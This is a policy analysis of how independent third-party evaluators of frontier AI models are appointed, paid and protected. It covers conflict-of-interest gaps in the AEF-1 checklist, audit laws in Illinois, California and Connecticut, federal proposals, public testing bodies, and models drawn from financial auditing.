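Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so the evaluators largely wrote their own rules. AEF-1 requires that the evaluated company have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR used the checklist in its spring risk report.

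Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the standard. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job. One evaluator on METR's November report on Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee also worked on METR's spring report, which covered OpenAI. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

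AEF-1 also restricts competitors less than it restricts the company under evaluation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now examining OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement because of it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire, and Mowshowitz thought the assessment looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

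Bak-Coleman thinks the industry has clearly captured the evaluations. His examples are good evidence that the checklist is too narrow, but they do not show that anyone changed a finding, and METR's criticism of Anthropic in May is some evidence against capture. Strict rules would also be hard to meet at first, since many of the people who understand the largest models have worked for the companies that build them. But asking about recent jobs and current discussions about future ones would take almost no effort and would let readers decide for themselves.

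Disclosure cannot remove the pressure that METR and Redwood described in August. An evaluator with no shares, fee or job offer can still want the developer to invite it back. A law requiring outside audits would weaken that pressure, because the developer would have to let some evaluator in.

### Broken promise or sound start?

Critics say OpenAI's agreements fall well short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI often approves the evaluators' staff and chooses whom they interview. It also noted OpenAI's admission that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Transluce itself has said its access is not comparable to an employee's, so the critics are right on this point.

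The difference in access matters because employees can follow up on what they come across. Someone with broad access who reads a worried message about an unfamiliar test can look up the test, ask its author about it and search for similar cases. An evaluator who has to request each step must already suspect what is there, and each request reveals to the company what the evaluator is looking for. Developers can offer more access, as Anthropic did in its agreement with METR, though Anthropic has applied those terms to only one organisation.

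There is still a reasonable case for starting with narrow access. OpenAI has to protect its secrets from people it cannot fully supervise, and no law required it to allow these evaluations. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. An evaluator with a precise claim to test and the right records may learn more in four months than one with broad access to a huge company and no clear question. Access can also grow, as it did when the Hugging Face investigators reported gaps in their data and OpenAI gave them four times as many transcripts.

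This defence depends on evaluators disclosing the limits on their work and on developers later relaxing those limits. Apollo and Transluce have a right to explain how restrictions affected their work, which METR and Redwood lacked in the summer pilot. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the current pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Once Transluce has published its list of the requests OpenAI refused, outsiders will be able to check how many OpenAI grants in the later assessment.

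## AI evaluation laws and public bodies: who appoints evaluators and who receives their reports

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic invited outside evaluators in, but they are free to stop. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California and Connecticut will instead approve evaluators whom companies can choose to use. Two proposals in Congress would combine official approval with regular audits. All of these schemes call for independent evaluators, but their definitions of independence differ.

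### Illinois: a compulsory audit that the developer commissions

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 7 July 2026. California and New York have no equivalent to its audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a company with annual revenue above $500 million that trains the models requiring the most computing power must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

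The auditor checks whether the company has complied with these duties, which is narrower than testing whether a model is safe. The company writes its own plan, so an auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed a weak one.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body has to approve the choice. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of advanced models. To keep the auditor independent, the Act requires that neither side have a financial interest in the other and that payment not depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would disqualify an auditor. That could matter to an evaluator like Faculty, whose owner does other business with Anthropic. The audit provisions also do not limit how many years an auditor may keep the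 same client.

Auditors get broader access. The developer must give them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It may require them to read the material on its premises, take no notes and keep what they learn confidential.

The auditor's report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Even if those officials ask to see the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

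The Illinois Act gives auditors a weaker right to speak than METR has under its agreement with Anthropic. It gives them no right to dispute a redaction in public, and it lets the developer impose confidentiality. If a redaction removed the evidence for a serious finding, the auditor might be unable to alert anyone.

The developer does take a risk if it abuses this control. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. Even the higher penalty is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company large enough to need an audit, though the publicity would probably do it more harm.

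### California: approved evaluators, but no duty to hire one

California's SB 813 creates a category of approved evaluator called the independent verification organization (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency will be a designation body, a public body that decides which auditors qualify as IVOs and can withdraw their approval. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria.

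Independence here has more to do with control than it does in Illinois. The agency must consider whether an IVO's operations and management are independent of the company it assesses, and whether that company could control its conclusions. The company may pay the IVO at market rates if the amount does not depend on the result. The agency must also set up a procedure for suspending or removing an IVO for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security.

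Developers do not have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding, but it need not include its findings at individual companies.

Earlier drafts gave developers a stronger reason to seek approval. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would originally have designated the evaluators, and a developer sued over harm from a certified model would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This helps credibility by making a lenient certificate less valuable, but it also removes much of the incentive to seek one. The legislature also narrowed the definition of an audit. A draft analysed by the California State Assembly included assessments against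 "an advanced safety standard", but the final definition covers only the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors whether or not they become IVOs. From 2029, anyone selling audits of AI companies' compliance with California law must be registered. The law's independence rules, as set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), are the most detailed of any of these laws. Auditors may not review their own work, or audit a company in which they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the matter being audited. People may not discuss a job with a company while they are auditing it.

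The last rule covers the situation of the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, although METR's report was not an audit of compliance with state law. Earlier versions would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited, but the final text lets them apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can also satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, which are demanding but were written mainly with financial accounts in mind.

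AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company. The report must identify anything the auditor could not assess and any serious gaps in its access. This information would be very useful to outsiders, but neither California law requires the company to publish the report or send it to the state.

Illinois requires audits but has no process for approving auditors. California has such a process but does not require developers to be audited. A developer could meet the Illinois requirement by using an IVO approved by California, though neither state requires this.

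### Connecticut's pilot and two proposals in Congress

Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* describes Connecticut's scheme as a four-year pilot in which companies can earn seals of approval. The department of consumer protection may approve up to five organisations, and the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy must evaluate the results, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill analysis (2026). Participation is voluntary and the state sets the safety standards, as Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), emphasised when it welcomed the vote.

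State standards prevent an IVO from attracting customers by inventing an easy test, but it can still attract them by applying a hard test leniently. Companies seeking approval have little reason to choose an IVO that often refuses it. The pilot's evaluators could check for leniency by comparing how often each IVO approves similar systems and having a second team repeat some assessments.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys IVO laws and designs across the United States. An Ohio bill would require independence from the whole AI industry, a much stricter test than independence from one client. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department.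 A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also provides for twice-yearly audits but would leave the licensing mainly to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The June draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would make it harder for a developer to punish a critical evaluator by suing it, but it would also prevent people harmed by a model from suing an evaluator that had carelessly passed it. Such lawsuits discipline lenient financial auditors, so the immunity would make official oversight of IVOs more important.

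Congress might displace some of the state schemes. The draft would override certain state AI laws, and Illinois already plans to let developers satisfy its Act by complying with an equivalent federal law, if that law requires independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's.

Evaluation laws also determine what officials may do with a finding. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Officials would have no power to respond to a serious defect below that threshold, even if an evaluator reported it through an ideal reporting line.

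### Three public bodies that test AI

Governments also test models themselves. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The department renamed the centre in June 2025 and asked it to evaluate models, help develop voluntary standards and defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. CAISI does not enforce safety rules, but one director oversees its testing, standards work and promotion of American interests.

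The proposals in Congress would add to these roles. If CAISI licensed an IVO, and CAISI's staff later found a serious defect in a model the IVO had passed, the centre would have to question a body it had approved. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a designation body should not carry out evaluations because of such conflicts. Congress could put licensing in another part of the Commerce Department, but the secretary would still be responsible for both.

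Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the country's AI industry. The institute tests models largely by agreement with developers. It is not a regulator and cannot stop a release, so its staff, like the NTSB's, have no licensing decisions of their own to defend. Unlike the NTSB, it depends on a minister who wants the AI industry to grow and on companies that can withdraw their cooperation.

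The EU AI Office has the legal power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It is part of the European Commission's directorate for digital policy, which also funds and promotes AI. In 2024, the Commission set up separate units within the office for AI safety, for regulation and compliance, and for innovation, all under one head.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this, including members of a scientific panel that advises the office. These experts must be independent of all AI providers. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a company that refuses.

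The developer neither selects these experts nor decides whether to admit them, so they are in a much stronger position than auditors under any American state's law. But they work on the Commission's behalf, and Article 92 gives them no independent right to publish. If the Commission did not want to upset a company investing heavily in Europe, it could decline to order an evaluation or respond weakly to unfavorable findings.

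Legal power is also of limited use to a body that cannot design and run its own tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three exercises in which AI safety institutes from different countries tested models together. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Britain and Singapore led the 2025 exercise on AI agents, whereas the study cites the EU AI Office as an example of a body that ran tests others had designed. This secondary role is a reason to ask how many skilled testers the office has, although it does not show that the office would struggle with an investigation of its own.

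### Auditors who answer to the board

Company auditing offers a model that already works on a large scale. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act makes a committee of independent directors, the audit committee, directly responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing a listed company's outside auditor. The auditor reports to that committee, so the executives who prepare the accounts do not control the firm that checks them. Committee members may not take consulting fees from the company, and the auditor may not sell it certain other services.

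The company still pays its auditor, but a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the work of audit firms. Compulsory fees from companies fund the PCAOB, and the financial markets regulator approves its budget.

AI developers could quickly give the job of hiring auditors to directors who had no part in releasing the models. Illinois law does not specify who inside a company must hire its auditor, so an amendment could require this. Transluce's right to approach OpenAI's safety committee is a step in this direction, but the published terms do not make the committee Transluce's client.

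The comparison is weaker for the directors' motives. Shareholders lose money if the accounts are false, so directors who represent them have a good reason to want an honest audit. If a model helps someone carry out a cyberattack, much of the harm falls on people who own no shares. Directors might fear lawsuits and bad publicity, but they might also decide that a delayed release would cost shareholders more.

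Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest plan for adapting company auditing to AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They recommend that full reports go to boards and executives and, in some cases, regulators, while the public receives a summary or a redacted version. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, and people moving between auditors and developers in either direction would observe cooling-off periods. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Policymakers would also create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need the government's final approval.

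On payment, they call only for urgent work on alternatives to developers paying. Several work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they know the practical difficulties well but also stand to gain from demand for audits.

### A common fund and an outside arbitrator

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers no longer choose their evaluators or pay them directly. Companies would pay compulsory, sliding-scale fees into a common fund. A designation body would decide which IVOs qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign them to companies and pay them. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would have any part in running the fund.

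Approving IVOs does not stop developers from choosing lenient ones, but having an administrator assign them does. Suppose a designation body approves ten competent IVOs, of which five catch 80% of serious defects and five catch only 40%. If the administrator assigns them at random, they catch 60% on average. If developers may choose and can tell which ones are lenient, the figure could fall to 40%, even though every IVO is honest.

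Before testing began, an IVO would record its questions, its methods and the evidence it needed. A developer that objected to a request would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision if the two sides could not agree. An IVO could also give as its result that it had too little evidence to judge the system, so a developer could not pass by withholding records.

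The full report would go to the company and the designation body, and to a regulator or court if the company needed to correct something. A business using the model would receive the findings relevant to its use, but not the developer's secrets. Standards bodies would get anonymous data on common failures. The public would get a short statement of the evaluation's result, scope and limitations, with less supporting detail than Illinois requires. Readers would have to rely heavily on the designation body to notice a bad evaluation.

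| Question | Audits in Illinois | Audits in California | Accounts of listed US companies | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the evaluator? | Nobody | A state agency, if the auditor wants IVO status | The PCAOB registers audit firms | A designation body |
| Who chooses it? | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | The board's audit committee | The fund's administrator |
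| Who pays? | The developer | The company may pay | The company | Companies, through a common fund |
| Who receives the full report? | The developer | The audited company | The audit committee | The company and the designation body |
| What must the public see? | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing about the findings | The auditor's opinion on the accounts | A short statement of the result and its limits |

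The fund would also set aside money for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto. These would serve much the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The designation body would review a mix of random cases, important cases and cases that had attracted complaints.

The precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite for the fund are only partly reassuring. The PCAOB's compulsory fees pay for the oversight of auditors, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, but for years the agency could not spend them on monitoring drugs after approval. Companies that cannot choose their evaluator may still lobby over what the fund pays for.

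The designation body would also have a conflict of interest, because it would approve IVOs, as a licensing official does, and then inspect their work. It might prefer not to discover that an IVO had missed a serious defect. The proposal separates the fund from the designation body but leaves approval and quality review in the same body. A second office with its own head could do the reviews.

### The case for independent reporting lines

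A developer that voluntarily lets evaluators in controls their access, often their funding and at least part of what they publish. Each form of control strengthens the others. An evaluator who could publish freely could report that the developer had refused access, and one with secure funding could risk not being invited back. An evaluator who has neither protection may decide not to ask for records that might embarrass the developer.

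A company can influence its evaluators without threatening them. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work arguing that researchers who depend on a company's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger future access. They therefore count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish, can run and repeat the tests, and can continue their work over time. On their scale, a philanthropic grant gives an evaluator full control of its resources for as long as the grant lasts, but free credits from a provider give only partial control because the provider can withdraw them. METR used such credits in its inquiry at OpenAI and admitted that concern about future invitations had affected its drafting.

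Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are an example of companies choosing and paying their own evaluators. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could try another, so the agencies had an incentive to please the banks. Kalkar and colleagues recount how investors relied on top grades for securities that were backed by risky mortgages and collapsed when house prices fell. Other failures also contributed to the crisis.

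An independent line would benefit careful developers too, because readers would have less reason to discount the clean reports they had earned.

### Why other problems may deserve priority

The main objection is that evaluators would still depend on the developer for information. Kalkar and colleagues report a case involving Michigan's auditor general, a public official whom no software company appoints or pays. The auditor general's office asked the state's unemployment agency for data from an automated system. The agency relied on an outside developer to retrieve the data and failed to supply complete, credible data on time, and the gaps hampered later audits. An AI developer could hamper evaluators in a similar way without openly refusing their requests.

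Technical limits make this dependence worse. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, of which only the lower two are feasible now. At the first level, which is current best practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, which nobody yet knows how to reach. A fully independent auditor would face the same limits, and employees might volunteer less to an evaluator sent by the state than to one invited by their managers.

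Expertise is scarce as well. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious defect. An evaluator close to the developer detects 80% of these defects but omits a quarter of its findings from its reports, so readers learn of 60%. A fully independent evaluator reports everything it finds but detects only 40% because it has less experience with such models. The chance of a defect after a clean report is then about 4.3% with the first evaluator and 6.3% with the second. Independence helps in this example only if the omissions it prevents outnumber the extra defects missed through inexperience. Long cooling-off periods could make the shortage worse, at least until universities and professional bodies train more people.

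Evaluators who work for a separate employer may still move in the same social circles as developers' staff. Kalkar and colleagues quote research by Bogen and others that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, who often share ideas about which dangers matter. If every qualified evaluator overlooks the same problem, assigning them at random will not reveal it. Recruiting people from other fields, such as medicine or labour law, might help more. Incentives still matter, however. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly when someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and checked their readings.

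A designation body can also fall under the industry's influence. California's agency must include engineers from competing AI companies in the groups that advise on its criteria. These engineers know the technology and may expose one another's excuses, but they share an interest in undemanding standards. In a small market, officials might also prefer a quiet warning to removing an evaluator. If Connecticut approved five IVOs and removed two for poor work, only three would remain to serve every participating company. Government designation did not stop the rating agencies of 2008 from inflating grades, and it may have made investors more willing to trust those grades.

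These are strong arguments against spending years on a new institution before improving access and training, but weaker ones against small changes to existing laws. Illinois could require auditors to send their full reports directly to the attorney general, which would need no extra experts or further access to the developer's systems. The state would have to protect the secrets in those reports, but its Act already exempts any unredacted copies it holds from freedom of information requests.
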